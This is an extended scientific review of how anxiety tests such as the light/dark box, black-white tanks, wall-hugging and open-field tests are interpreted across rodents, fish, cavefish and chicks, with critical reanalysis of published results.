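Researchers have run the standard anxiety tests on day-active rodents mainly to study winter depression in people. They usually house the animals on short or dim days for some weeks, then compare their scores with those of animals kept on normal days.

One such experiment used degus, South American rodents that are active by day. The experimenters kept them for three weeks on either five or twelve hours of light a day. The five-hour group showed more depression-like behavior in two tests, one measuring their liking for a sweet solution and the other how long they floated without swimming when put in water. They also showed more anxiety-like behavior than the twelve-hour group in the open field, but the two groups did not differ in the light/dark box.

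Nile grass rats also showed no change in the light/dark box when their days were shortened or dimmed. *Melatonin and Depression*, a review, reports that grass rats kept for six weeks on five hours of light a day drank less of a sweet solution and floated for longer, but spent no more or less time in the light side of the box. In *Depression-Like Responses Induced by Daytime Light Deficiency in the Diurnal Grass Rat*, Leach, Adidharma and Yan (2013) looked for signs of depression in grass rats kept under 50 lux, rather than 1,000 lux, for twelve hours a day. According to the review, after four weeks the animals on dim days floated for longer than those on bright days, but the two groups did not differ in the light/dark test or in how much they moved in the open field.

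A treatment that made degus more anxious did not shorten their time in the lit side of the light/dark box, although it should have if the test measured anxiety in degus as it is supposed to in mice. The lit side may not frighten a day-active animal, in which case a degu could become much more anxious without its time there changing. In the straight-line equation, b would then be close to zero for this test in this species. The open field could still measure anxiety in degus, because open space can be threatening even if light is not.

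Fat sand rats, another day-active species, offer some support for this explanation. *The darkness and the light*, a review of day-active rodents as models of winter depression, reports that sand rats on short days were more anxious in the elevated plus maze. The maze is a raised cross with two open arms and two walled ones, and the threat comes from open space and height. An hour of bright light at the start of each day reduced the anxiety, whereas it would be expected to increase it if light itself alarmed them.

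It's also possible that the box works and the open-field result is misleading. The short-day degus were active for less time, and their activity was no longer confined to the light phase. If the open-field score depended partly on movement, less active animals would have appeared more anxious. More speculatively, the short days may have had two effects that canceled out in the box, with anxiety keeping the degus out of the light and a shortage of daylight drawing them toward it. The Kyoto work on calcineurin-deficient mice showed that bright-space and open-space tests can disagree even in a nocturnal species.

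Refinetti and Kenagy (2018), in *Diurnally Active Rodents for Laboratory Research*, recorded the activity of four day-active rodent species and found that grass rats and antelope ground squirrels kept more strictly to the light hours than degus and Mongolian gerbils did. If a result depends on being day-active, it should therefore be stronger in grass rats than in degus.

Three null results in the light/dark box are consistent with the box being insensitive to anxiety in these animals, but they do not establish it, because short or dim days may not have made the grass rats anxious. Researchers could test this more directly by giving untreated degus or grass rats an established anti-anxiety drug. If the drug lengthened their time in the light, as it does in mice, the box would still be measuring something like anxiety. Researchers could also move the cover from the dark half to the lit half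 to see whether a day-active animal goes to the dark side for the darkness or for the shelter.

### Six species of fish in a black and white tank

Researchers test fish in a tank that is half black and half white. Most species they have tested prefer the black half. This preference is called scototaxis, and many researchers treat a stronger one as a sign of greater anxiety.

*A Comparative Analysis of the Preference for Dark Environments in Five Teleosts* (Maximino, Marques de Brito and colleagues, 2007) compared six species in this way, although its title mentions five. Teleosts are the group that contains most living fish. Each fish spent five minutes in a central compartment before the experimenters removed the sliding doors and let it swim freely for 15 minutes. A single bulb lit the whole tank evenly, so the halves differed in color but not in the light that fell on them. Other fish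 of each species swam in an all-black or an all-white tank.

Maximino and colleagues reasoned that if white is aversive, a fish should avoid the white half of a two-colored tank and swim more in an all-white one. The table gives the average times in the two-colored tank and the results for movement.

| Species | Seconds in black half | Seconds in white half | Movement in the all-white tank |
|---|---|---|---|
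| Nile tilapia, males | 895 | 4 | No clear difference |
| Zebrafish | 845 | 41 | No clear difference |
| Nile tilapia, females | 698 | 201 | Less than in the all-black tank |
| Lambari | 628 | 333 | More |
| Banded knifefish | 627 | 254 | More |
| Cardinal tetra | 367 | 365 | More |

Guppies, the sixth species, also spent more time in the black half, but neither sex moved significantly more in the white tank.

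Some of these numbers should be treated with caution. The lambari times add up to more than the session's 900 seconds. The cardinal tetra's averages are almost equal, although the text reports a significant preference for black. The exceptions to the rule that white is aversive also differ between sections. The abstract lists the Nile tilapia and the banded knifefish. The discussion lists the tilapia and female guppies, which fits the movement results better, and the conclusion lists only the tilapia.

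The tilapia is an exception. Males stayed in the black half for all but a few seconds, a stronger preference than in any other species, but by the movement criterion they did not find white aversive. Maximino and colleagues suggest that fish which did not swim more in the white tank may have been freezing. That is plausible, but if both more and less movement can show that white is aversive, the movement score can't be used to test whether it is. The deer mice pose the same problem, because a frightened animal might run or freeze.

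### Camouflage or anxiety

Maximino and colleagues attribute the preference for black to crypsis, or blending into the background. All the species they chose have dark backs, so a predator looking down would find them harder to see against black than against white.

This explanation is compatible with anxiety, since an anxious fish may go to the black half because it is harder to see there. If more anxious zebrafish look harder for cover, time in the black half still ranks them correctly against each other. Maximino and colleagues mention that alcohol and anti-anxiety drugs change the zebrafish's preference, though for the drugs they had only a personal communication. Comparisons between species are much less reliable, because a pale fish could be just as anxious and have no reason to choose black.

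Pecunioso, Aleotti and Agrillo (2024), in *Do body colour and sociability impact scototaxis response of fish?*, tested this with 24 fish from each of four species that differ in appearance. Each fish swam alone in a small tank with a transparent floor, placed on a screen that was half black and half white. After five minutes the halves switched sides, and the test went on for another five. The researchers expected every species to prefer black to some extent, since a body reflects little light in a dark place, but a weaker preference in fish that a white floor could also hide.

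The table shows the preference for black as an effect size, the number of standard deviations between the average share of time and an even split. Negative values mean a preference for white. The last column shows where the fish stayed in a second experiment, which tested 20 fish of one species together.

| Species and appearance | First 5 minutes | Last 5 minutes | Whole test | In a shoal of 20 |
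|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black phantom tetra, dark | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.49 | Black half |
| Glass catfish, largely transparent | 3.69 | 0.89 | 2.31 | Black half |
| Cardinal tetra, iridescent stripe | −0.22 | 1.08 | 0.49 | White half at first, then less clear |
| Albino Corydoras catfish, white | 0.79 | −0.05 | 0.42 | White half |

When fish were tested alone, the dark and white species behaved roughly as the camouflage explanation predicts. The phantom tetras strongly preferred black throughout the test. The albino catfish preferred it only in the first five minutes, and their preference over the whole test fell just short of statistical significance. If researchers treated these scores as measures of anxiety, they would have to conclude that the catfish were much calmer than the tetras. But camouflage could explain why an equally anxious catfish would score lower.

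Pecunioso and colleagues expected glass catfish to have a weak preference, because a transparent body should blend into either background, but these fish had the strongest preference of all the species tested. A third possible explanation is that the fish prefer whatever resembles their home. Glass catfish live in large, turbid rivers and may be used to murky water.

The albino catfish is also an awkward test of camouflage. It is a pale aquarium variety of a darker wild fish, so natural selection has had little time to match its background preference to its color. Either the catfish learn which background hides them, which the experiment did not examine, or something else about albino fish weakens the preference. Their eyes could be the cause, since albino and pigmented rodents react differently to light.

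Testing fish in groups also helps compare the explanations. Each fish runs less risk in a shoal, so if the preference for black reflects anxiety, it should weaken in a group. Pecunioso and colleagues predicted this for all four species, citing an earlier study in which zebrafish in groups of eight preferred black less than those in groups of four. The cardinal tetras and albino catfish did shift toward white in a shoal. The phantom tetras shifted toward black instead, with 99% of the fish in the black half. Camouflage can account for both the phantom tetras and the albino catfish, because a dark shoal is conspicuous on white, while a group of white fish may blend into a white floor better than a single one.

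The evidence from the shoals is weak, however. Each species had only one shoal, so the 120 counts of it are not independent observations. The second experiment also used deeper water, a different measure and different materials, so Pecunioso and colleagues could not compare it statistically with the first. They add that the four species differ in much besides color and come from two orders that separated about 90–100 million years ago. Comparing dark and pale fish of one species would be a better test.

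Camouflage explains the differences between the species better than anxiety does, although the glass catfish is a clear exception. Anxiety may still explain why an individual fish hides more or less than others of its species. If so, a researcher can use the tank to test a drug on zebrafish, but not to determine whether zebrafish are more anxious than albino catfish.

### Brightness of light and shade of background

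"Dark" can mean that little light falls on a place or that its surfaces are black. The explanations above rely on different meanings, because masking depends on how much light reaches the animal's eyes and camouflage on how the animal's body contrasts with its background.

Changing the lamp's brightness barely affects that contrast. Suppose a fish reflects 5% of the light, a black floor also reflects 5%, and a white floor reflects 80%. The fish matches the black floor, but the white floor is 16 times as bright as the fish whether the lamp gives 10 lux or 400. A brighter lamp does make the whole scene easier to see.

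The usual tests mix these properties in different ways. In a rodent light/dark box, the dark half is dimmer, covered and often black. The 2007 fish tank varied only the color. In the first experiment by Pecunioso and colleagues, the white half was a lit screen, so it was both paler and a light source. In the second, they put white plastic on the walls and floor of one half and hung a lamp above it. The lamp should have repelled light-averse fish, so it can't easily explain why the albino catfish went to the white half, but it may have contributed to the phantom tetras' near-total avoidance of that half.

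An experimenter could separate light avoidance from camouflage seeking by putting the lamp over the black half. Fish that avoid light should then move to the dim white half, and fish that seek camouflage should stay on black. Neither study included this condition. Maximino and colleagues cite work on bluegill sunfish, whose preference for the dark side depended on how bright the other side was and on whether a predator was present. Background color is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for that species.

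### Zebrafish larvae and Danionella

The preference can also reverse with age within a species. Adult zebrafish prefer the dark side of a divided tank, but larvae about a week old usually avoid it. If avoiding one side reflects anxiety at both ages, more time in the light suggests a calmer adult but a more anxious larva, so scoring larvae like adults would rank the most anxious ones as the calmest.

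Larvae of a closely related fish react to light differently again. Lindemann, Kalix and colleagues (2022) compared six-day-old zebrafish with *Danionella cerebrum*, a tiny fish that remains transparent as an adult, in *A comparative analysis of Danionella cerebrum and zebrafish (Danio rerio) larval locomotor activity*. The two lineages separated about 36 million years ago. The researchers call their procedure a light-dark test, but the larvae could not choose between a light and a dark side. Each larva swam in its own small well, lit from below, and the light switched off or on every ten minutes.

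Before the first change in light, both species swam at about 4 mm per second. When the light went off, zebrafish sped up to about 10 mm per second within a second, and *Danionella* only to about 6. Three seconds after the light came back on, *Danionella* were swimming at about 14 mm per second and zebrafish at less than 4. The zebrafish, but not *Danionella*, then slowed to below their normal level of activity.

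Over the full ten minutes, the two species behaved much more alike. Both swam faster in the dark than in the light, zebrafish by a factor of 1.4 and *Danionella* by 1.6. Their responses therefore look similar when scored by average speed but opposite when scored by the first few seconds. The rule for mammals also does not hold for these fish, since zebrafish are active by day but their larvae swam faster in the dark.

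Lindemann and colleagues attribute the opposite startle responses to habitat. In a 36 cm column of water, about 80% of *Danionella* larvae stayed in the bottom third and about 80% of zebrafish larvae in the top third. In the wild, *Danionella* live in turbid streams and have been found more than 30 cm below the surface, while zebrafish spawn in shallow, usually clear water. Sudden light would then be unusual for *Danionella*, and sudden darkness for zebrafish.

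Body color does not explain the difference. Larvae of a mutant zebrafish strain lack pigment and are transparent, like *Danionella*, yet they startled most strongly when the light went off, as ordinary zebrafish did.

*Danionella* also kept closer to the walls than zebrafish did while the light was on, which many researchers would interpret as anxiety. Lindemann and colleagues do not rule out anxiety, but consider it premature to call a species more anxious on the basis of one behavior and prefer to explain the difference by habitat. They did not test this explanation by raising larvae in different light, so it rests on the match between where the fish live and how they react.

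## Wall-hugging in rodents, sighted fish and blind cavefish

Wall-hugging is common beyond laboratory rodents and *Danionella* larvae. *Wall-following behavior*, a review by Scharf and Farji-Brener, describes it in species ranging from single-celled organisms to humans.

The proposed motives for wall-hugging fall into three groups. An animal may stay by a wall for defense, because the wall leads to shelter or lowers the risk from predators. It may be exploring, either to find a way out or to get its bearings, especially when it can't see well. Or the wall may offer something useful, such as prey that moves along it. Unfamiliar places are often stressful, so an animal may be anxious and exploring at the same time. Wall-hugging may also have no motive, because an animal that keeps moving forward in a closed arena will run into the walls whether or not it seeks them.

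Biologists who study cavefish usually speak of wall-following, which means moving along a wall, but an open-field score normally counts any time near the wall, including time spent still.

### From rats to zebrafish

In 1988, Treit and Fundytus proposed wall-hugging as a test for anti-anxiety drugs in rats, and in 1994, Simon and colleagues proposed it as an index of anxiety in mice. The review *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* gives the usual explanation for fish too, that they avoid open spaces because of predators. It adds that people with agoraphobia keep to the edges in a human version of the open-field test, and that zebrafish larvae hug the walls more when irritating chemicals are in the water.

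Researchers sometimes extend an interpretation from one species to another with only a citation as support. *Multi-parameter Behavioral Phenotyping of the MPP+ Model of Parkinson's Disease in Zebrafish* defines wall-hugging in larvae as an anxiety-like behavior and cites Treit and Fundytus, who worked on rats. This interpretation is now routine for adult fish too. In *Thinking outside the boxes*, Kalueff, Stewart and colleagues (2026) asked zebrafish laboratories which behavioral tests they found most useful. Twenty replied, and 35% of them ranked the open-field test second. The survey describes swimming at the periphery in this test as protective and the center as aversive.

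Drug experiments give the interpretation better support. Rai, Del Rosario Hernandez and Creton (2026), in *Brewing Anxiety*, placed five-day-old zebrafish larvae individually in round wells 35 mm wide. They divided each well into a center and an edge of equal area, so a larva with no preference should spend half its time in each. Undrugged larvae spent a median of 71% of the first hour near the edge. Larvae in a strong caffeine solution, which the researchers expected to make them anxious, spent 95% of it there. In a second experiment, adding the anti-anxiety drug diazepam to the caffeine lowered the figure from 96% to 87%. The larvae also became more active, so the drug had not simply sedated them.

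Earlier studies disagreed about whether diazepam reduces wall-hugging in zebrafish larvae. Rai and colleagues suggest that calm larvae have little anxiety for the drug to remove. If that is right, most of the 71% wall-hugging in undrugged larvae must come from something other than anxiety. The drug results then support using *changes* in wall-hugging as a measure of anxiety in these larvae, but they are not evidence that a species with a higher baseline is more anxious.

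### Blind cavefish and sighted tetras in a new tank

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small river fish with close relatives that live in caves and have lost their eyes. Researchers filmed both forms in an unfamiliar tank, either in bright light or in the dark with an infrared camera.

In the dark, both sighted and blind fish swam along the walls, with small but significant differences. The blind fish swam more nearly parallel to the wall, followed it with fewer breaks, and reached a high, sustained speed sooner. In the light, the sighted fish either stayed motionless near the wall for long periods or moved slowly around the center of the tank without following the walls.

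If an experimenter recorded only the time spent near the wall, a blind fish quickly circling the tank and a sighted fish sitting still beside the glass would both score high, though only the sighted fish resembles a frightened mouse in a corner. The blind fish hardly left the wall, so they may even have scored higher than the most anxious-looking animal in the experiment.

The researchers concluded that wall-following is a way of exploring without vision. Sighted tetras follow walls only when they can't see, while the blind fish do it more steadily. Both forms can do it, which suggests that they inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Anxiety doesn't easily explain why sighted fish follow walls in the dark and not in bright light, where a predator could more easily spot them.

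Anxiety could still be part of the explanation. Sudden darkness may alarm a day-active fish and lead it to seek shelter along the wall, and being moved into a new tank is probably stressful for both the sighted and blind forms. But fear alone would not explain why the blind fish swim a steadier course, more parallel to the wall.

### How a moving fish senses a wall

Fish have a sense that land animals lack, the lateral line, which is a system of small sensors along the head and body that respond to the movement and pressure of water. *Swimming kinematics and hydrodynamic imaging in the blind Mexican cave fish* (Windsor, Tan and Montgomery, 2008) uses the term "hydrodynamic imaging" for the way cavefish sense nearby objects with it. The fish disturbs the water as it swims, a nearby object distorts that disturbance, and the lateral line detects the distortion.

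A blind cavefish swims by kicking its tail and then gliding. During the glide, the flow around its body is fairly stable, so a change in the flow is likely to mean that something is close by. Tan, Patton and Coombs, in *Are the swimming kinematics of blind cavefish (Astyanax mexicanus) adapted*, compare this way of sensing with a bat's echolocation, since in both cases the animal supplies the signal.

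A textbook idealization shows why the fish has to be close to the wall and moving. Treat the fish as a smooth body gliding through frictionless water. A wall then affects the flow at its skin as if a mirror-image fish were swimming on the other side, and the strength of the effect is roughly

signal ∝ v / d³

where v is the swimming speed and d the distance to the wall. A fish twice as far from the wall gets one eighth of the signal, and one that swims twice as fast gets twice the signal. A fish that stops gets none. (Real water is sticky and real fish are long, so the formula is a guide to the trend.) For a blind fish in an unfamiliar tank, then, swimming fast beside a wall is a way of finding out where the wall goes, and the middle of the tank provides almost no information. In *Fluid Flows Help Blind Fish Sense Surroundings*, a news report on experiments that filmed this flow, one of the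 researchers remarks that the fish keep going round and round the outside of a square tank.

None of this shows that the fish actively keeps to the wall. Most tanks have walls that are straight or curve around the fish, and a fish that swims forward in one will follow the wall if it merely turns a little whenever the wall blocks its path. To test whether fish do more than this, another group of researchers built a large goggle-shaped arena with a section of wall that bulged toward the fish (a convex wall). A fish that swims straight ahead leaves a convex wall behind, so only a fish that keeps turning toward the wall can follow it.

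The cavefish followed the convex walls more often than chance would predict, though less well as the curve became tighter. When the researchers disabled the lateral line, the fish became worse at following convex walls but followed straight and concave ones as well as before. This suggests that intact cavefish actively track the wall with the help of flow. But fish without a working lateral line can still circle an ordinary tank, either by touch or because the wall blocks their way. Cavefish also brush obstacles with their pectoral fins. So circling a round tank isn't enough to establish that a blind fish is using its lateral line, although the experiments make it likely.

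In *Do blind cavefish have behavioral specializations for active flow-sensing?* (2011), Tan and colleagues studied how blind and sighted fish link their kicks and glides into continuous straight runs. Blind fish did this less once they knew the arena, and also after losing the use of the lateral line. Neither change affected sighted fish. The decline with familiarity fits exploration well, because a fish that has learned the layout needs less new information. It also fits anxiety, because a frightened animal calms down, but anxiety doesn't predict the same decline after the loss of the lateral line.

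### Chinese cavefish with and without eyes

If wall-following makes up for missing vision, it should be stronger in other fish that have lost their eyes. In *Wall-following*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sinocyclocheilus*, a genus of 75 known species from southwestern China. Some of these species have normal eyes, some have tiny ones and some have none. The researchers filmed three fish from each of 13 species, one at a time, in a 45 by 28 cm rectangular tank. They counted a fish as wall-following when it swam at least two body lengths while staying within half a body length of the wall.

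| | Time spent wall-following | Distance along the wall (body lengths) | Speed along the wall (body lengths per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeless (2 species) | 70% | 190 | 0.52 |
| Tiny eyes (4 species) | 72% | 156 | 0.45 |
| Normal eyes (7 species) | 54% | 134 | 0.36 |

The eyeless fish followed walls faster and for longer distances than the fish with normal eyes. All the species followed walls to some extent, so Chen and colleagues think the habit is ancient and that life in caves strengthened it. They suggest that the eyeless species follow walls for protection and to find food, while the eyed ones do so mainly for defense and swim more slowly, which may reduce their risk of injury.

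The differences are less certain than they appear from the averages. The eyeless group was six fish from two species that share an ancestor, so one evolutionary change could account for both. Results varied widely between individual fish. One cave-dwelling species with normal eyes covered as much distance along the walls as the eyeless fish did, so cave life may matter in some way besides the loss of eyes.

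The design also left out some evidence relevant to anxiety. The researchers discarded recordings in which a fish never moved, and they tested in near-darkness (1.7 to 5 lux) partly because the eyed fish stopped moving in complete darkness. Unlike sighted Mexican tetras, then, not all sighted fish follow walls in the dark. Fish that freeze in the dark may be frightened, or they may simply be waiting until they can see.

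When Chen and colleagues put an object or a vibrating pump in the tank, eyeless fish came within 0.72 body lengths of it on average, and fish with normal eyes came within 1.35. The researchers suggest that the eyed fish could detect it from farther away, which fits the short range of flow sensing.

### What a closed arena does to a moving animal

Even an animal with no interest in walls spends a good deal of time near them, partly because there is more room near the edge of an arena than people tend to expect. In a round arena of radius R, the ring that makes up the outer fraction w of the radius has this share of the total area:

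1 − (1 − w)²

The outer tenth of the radius (w = 0.1) covers 1 − 0.81 = 19% of the floor, and the outer 30% covers about half. Rai and colleagues used this geometry to place their boundary 12.37 mm from the center of an arena with a 17.5 mm radius. The Parkinson's study of zebrafish larvae used a ring 3 mm wide in a smaller well. If that well was about 16 mm across, as is usual for that kind of plate, the ring would cover about 60% of the floor, and larvae with no preference for the wall would score higher there than in the caffeine study.

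The same correction changes the results for the Chinese cavefish. For a fish of average length (8.4 cm), the zone within half a body length of the walls is 4.2 cm wide and covers about 43% of the tank. The 54% for fish with normal eyes is only modestly above the share expected from area alone. This comparison is rough because time near the wall counted only when the fish swam far enough along it.

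Area is a fair baseline for an animal that is equally likely to be anywhere, but a walking or swimming animal isn't, because it tends to keep its direction and can't turn instantly. When it reaches the wall, it slides along it for a while before heading back inward. *RatInABox, a toolkit for modelling locomotion and neuronal activity in continuous environments* describes software that simulates a rat in an enclosure whose walls gently repel it. Because its turning speed is limited, the simulated rat still spends more time along walls and in corners than their area predicts, as real rats do.

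In *A model of animal movements in a bounded space*, Jeanson, Blanco and colleagues (2003) modeled how cockroaches move in a round arena. Near the edge, a simulated cockroach walks along the wall and has a constant chance per second of leaving it. Away from the edge, it wanders at random. These two rules reproduced where the real cockroaches spent their time.

The share of time at the edge then depends on two averages, the length of a stay at the wall (S) and the length of a trip through the middle (M):

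share at the edge = S / (S + M)

Suppose a calm animal stays at the wall for 20 seconds at a time and takes 10 seconds to cross the middle. It spends 67% of its time at the edge, even if the edge zone is only 19% of the area. A second calm animal stays at the wall just as long but follows the same paths through the middle at twice the speed, so it crosses in 5 seconds and spends 80% of its time at the edge. An anxious animal that moves at the first one's speed but stays at the wall for 40 seconds at a time also spends 80% of its time there, so a single edge score can't distinguish the fast animal from the anxious one.

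The cockroach model shows that a simple rule is enough to produce wall-hugging, but it doesn't rule out anxiety. The model takes the chance of leaving the wall from observations of the animals, so it would fit just as well if they rarely left because they feared the open. For fruit flies, *Modeling Drosophila Positional Preferences in Open Field Arenas* combines a tendency to keep going straight with an attraction to the wall, while Soibam, Mann and colleagues (2012), in *Open-field arena boundary is a primary object of exploration for Drosophila*, treat the wall itself as something the flies explore.

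Convex walls help with this problem in insects too. In *Interpreting animal wall-following behavior*, Creed and Miller (1990) combined computer simulations with experiments on American cockroaches, which biologists had considered strongly attached to walls. More than half of the running cockroaches left a convex wall if its curve was less than a meter in diameter, so much of their wall-following in ordinary arenas may be passive. But cockroaches can also track a wall closely. *High-frequency steering maneuvers mediated by tactile cues* reports that they use their antennae to keep near the wall and make up to 25 turns a second to avoid its projections. The cockroaches that left the curved wall could therefore perhaps have followed it if they had tried.

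Geometry may also account for part of the caffeine effect in zebrafish larvae. Caffeine reduced the average change in a larva's heading between consecutive images from about 43 degrees to 26, and diazepam partly reversed a similar reduction. A larva that turns less should stay at the wall longer, whatever it feels. Rai and colleagues checked that reduced activity did not explain the wall-hugging but did not report the same check for turning. Wall-hugging could also cause the reduced turning, since a larva following a smooth wall has little need to turn sharply.

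### Observations that separate the explanations

Cocconi, Kuhn-Regnier and colleagues, in *Reconstructing the intrinsic statistical properties of intermittent locomotion*, propose comparing an animal with a random walker in the same enclosure, instead of assuming that time would be spread evenly over the floor. This removes the part of the wall-hugging score that comes from the enclosure. The rest may still reflect either anxiety or sensing, and an experimenter needs more than the share of time at the edge to tell which.

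Speed and pauses are the easiest observations to add. Flow sensing and the geometric account both require a moving animal, so long motionless stays by the wall make anxiety or rest a more likely explanation. Fast movement is weaker evidence against anxiety, because some frightened animals run. Distance from the wall also helps, because a fish that senses the wall should swim parallel to it at a short, fairly constant distance, while an animal that only bumps into walls should drift off when the wall curves away. However, an anxious animal may keep its distance as strictly as a fish that is sensing the wall.

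Measuring wall-hugging over time separates geometry from the other explanations, because an animal's turning circle doesn't shrink as it gets used to the box, although its speed may change. In animals with eyes, the best way to separate anxiety from sensing is to test them in darkness. Darkness should reduce wall-hugging if a lit open space causes it, and increase it if the animal follows the wall because it can't see.

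| Observation | Rats and mice | Sighted Mexican tetras | Blind Mexican cavefish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and pauses | Rats move less and stay in corners under bright light | In the light, motionless or slow | Fast and sustained swimming |
| Distance from the wall | Usually scored only as time in a zone | In the dark, along the wall but less parallel | Nearly parallel, even along convex walls |
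| Change as the arena becomes familiar | A decline would fit either anxiety or exploration | No clear change in straight swimming | Less straight swimming |
| Effect of darkness | Rats spend less time in corners in dim light | Wall-following appears | Wall-following persists without any use of light |
| Explanation that fits best | Anxiety, plus an unknown share from geometry | Possibly anxiety in the light, sensing in the dark | Sensing, with some help from the shape of the tank |

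The entries for rats rest partly on Bouwknecht and colleagues' comparison of dim and bright arenas. Light has opposite effects on wall-following in rats and sighted tetras. If both were given the same open-field test in the dark, the rats would hug the wall less than in the light, and the fish would follow it more.

In blind cavefish, the score rises with the fish's need for information about its surroundings, and any effect of anxiety (b in the straight-line equation) is unknown and possibly zero. In rats, geometry adds seconds that are unrelated to fear and depend on the animal's speed and turning and on the size of the arena. Scharf and Farji-Brener report that animals follow walls more in smaller arenas, so a mouse and a rat tested in the same box would have different baselines even if neither was afraid.

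Anxiety remains a reasonable explanation of part of the wall-hugging in rodents, but the evidence is weaker than routine use of the score implies. Open-field scores respond poorly to anti-anxiety drugs. Maze experiments also support the idea that rats travel along walls much as they follow trails, a habit that in nature helps them find food as well as manage fear. A rat with this habit would run beside the wall even when calm.

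The convex wall could also help here. A calm mouse that stays near the edge only because it keeps moving forward should leave the wall where it curves away, while an anxious mouse should turn to follow it. A mouse feeling its way with its whiskers would also turn, so the experimenter would need to run the test in both dim and bright light. If the mice followed the curve more closely in bright light, fear of open space would be the more likely reason.

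## Isolation and missing shelter in the empty arena

An empty arena pushes a moving animal toward its walls, and it also removes things the animal normally has, especially companions and hiding places. How much this matters depends on the species. A young chicken lives in a flock, so testing it alone is a disruption that a solitary animal would hardly notice. The loss of shelter also affects species differently. In Baier and colleagues' experiments, oldfield mice seemed to run from the looming disc mainly when they could reach a hut.

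### A compromise between the predator and the flock

Researchers after Hall treated almost everything an animal does in an open field as a measure of "emotionality". In 1980, Gordon Gallup and Susan Suarez proposed that chickens in the test are instead responding to capture and isolation. A human catches the bird, holds it and carries it away from its flock, which to a chick may amount to an encounter with a predator. The chick is then alone in the arena. Suarez and Gallup (1983) tested the role of isolation in *Social reinstatement and open-field testing in chickens*, where "social reinstatement" means getting back to one's companions.

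The two problems require opposite behavior. A young chick that has lost its mother or brood normally gives distress calls and walks about, which makes it easier to find. A chick that has noticed a predator goes quiet and stands still, because many predators hunt by sound and movement. A chick in the arena has reason to do both, and Gallup and Suarez regard its behavior as a compromise between the two.

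On this model, a chick that moves sooner is not necessarily less afraid. As an invented example, suppose a chick waits 60 + 20t − 15u seconds before it first moves, where t is its fear and u is its distress at being alone. A chick accustomed to living alone, with a fear of 4 and a distress of 0, waits 140 seconds. A chick from a flock, with a fear of 6 and a distress of 6, waits only 90 seconds even though it is more afraid. The score therefore reflects a second construct, distress at isolation, which shortens the wait while fear lengthens it.

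In *An Ethological Analysis of Open-Field Behaviour in Ducks Anas platyrhynchos*, the same two researchers had already tried several ways of changing one side of the compromise in ducklings. The middle column of the table lists the effect each change should have according to the model.

| Change to the test | Intended effect | When the ducklings began to call and move |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock beforehand | More fear | Later |
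| A human present | More fear | Later |
| Living alone before the test | Less need for company | Later |
| A cage-mate in the arena | Less need for company | Later |
| No food beforehand | More general arousal | No change |

Ducklings stay still for longer just after a shock, and also when they are sitting beside a cage-mate. An experimenter who used stillness as the sign of fear would conclude that the cage-mate had frightened the duckling. The model's explanation, that the duckling no longer had anyone to look for, is more believable.

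### Running toward other chicks

A model with two opposing motives can fit almost any result after the fact, unless there is separate evidence for each motive. Suarez and Gallup therefore began by measuring the need for company outside the open field. They placed 30 chicks, aged three and a half weeks, one at a time in a runway about 2.5 m long. The far end, behind clear plastic, held four other chicks, one or none. The experimenter timed how long each bird took to reach a line near the plastic, up to 20 minutes.

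Chicks ran fastest toward four birds, more slowly toward one, and most slowly when the compartment was empty. This suggests that isolated chicks want to rejoin others and that a larger group attracts them more.

The second experiment tested whether the chicks were simply curious about anything at the end of the runway. In it, 27 younger chicks ran toward another chick, an adult guinea pig or an empty compartment. On average, they reached the other chick more than four times as fast as they reached the guinea pig. The guinea pig attracted them no more than the empty compartment did, so curiosity doesn't explain the result.

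The chicks facing an empty compartment are a slight problem for the model. They were completely isolated, so under the model they should have moved about in search of company. They may have done so without it being recorded, because the experimenter noted only when they crossed the finish line. The runway is a better measure of attraction to visible companions than of searching.

### Chicks tested in pairs

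In the third experiment, Suarez and Gallup varied how many companions the chicks lost. Sixty chicks lived for ten days in groups of two, six or ten. The experimenters then put two birds from each group together in an open field about 89 cm square. The birds from groups of two had lost no companions, while those from groups of six and ten had lost four and eight.

The more companions the pair had lost, the sooner one of the two birds gave a distress call. The evidence is fairly weak, because the overall difference among the three groups was not significant and only the test for a steady trend was. The time before either bird walked out of the central square did not change reliably. Suarez and Gallup suggest that calling is the safer way to seek company, because a predator finds it harder to locate a sound than a moving bird, so a chick may call first and move later. If that is right, calls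 are a better measure of separation than walking.

The fourth experiment gave the clearest evidence from the open field. Eighty chicks lived in pairs for ten days. Then 16 entered the arena alone, 16 pairs entered as cage-mates and 16 pairs entered as strangers. Single birds called and walked sooner than pairs did. The comparison was biased against this result, because the experimenters timed each pair by whichever bird called or walked first, which gave each pair two chances to start early.

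Suarez and Gallup expected a cage-mate to be better company than a stranger, but the two kinds of pair did not differ in their average times. Six of 16 cage-mate pairs and two of 16 stranger pairs stayed in the central square for the whole 40 minutes. Suarez and Gallup report this difference as highly significant, with a chi-square of 12.51. That seems to be a mistake, because a standard chi-square test on these counts gives about 2.7, which is not significant. The safer conclusion is that any companion of the same age reduces the need to search.

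The handling, the arena and the light were the same for all the birds, so the experiment separates the effect of isolation from the effects of the rest of the test. It doesn't show why the quiet pairs stayed still. Suarez and Gallup regard their stillness as a defense against predators, but a chick with company might also sit still because it is comfortable.

### Older chicks and adult hens

A chick's need for company should weaken as it grows up and stops depending on others for warmth and protection. In their fifth experiment, Suarez and Gallup took 55 chicks from groups, 11 at each of five ages, and tested each one alone in the open field. They counted the floor lines each bird crossed in the three minutes after it left the central square.

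| Age | Lines crossed | Droppings per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 27.6 | 0.29 |
| 14 days | 17.5 | 0.39 |
| 21 days | 16.8 | 0.36 |
| 30 days | 9.2 | 0.17 |
| 40 days | 4.8 | 0.14 |

Older chicks also took longer to start calling, walking and trying to escape. The largest change came between 21 and 30 days of age, when the time to the first call rose about 23-fold. Chicks grow more adult plumage at about that age, so Suarez and Gallup suspect that younger chicks seek the flock partly to keep warm.

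The oldest birds look the most frightened if fear is measured by movement, but the least frightened if it is measured by droppings, Hall's original sign. Suarez and Gallup favor the first conclusion because they think fear should suppress droppings, whose smell could attract a predator. Hall, by contrast, took more droppings to mean more fear. The age comparison doesn't show whether the birds became more afraid or merely less eager for company. Each age group also came from a single brooder, which may account for some of the difference between ages.

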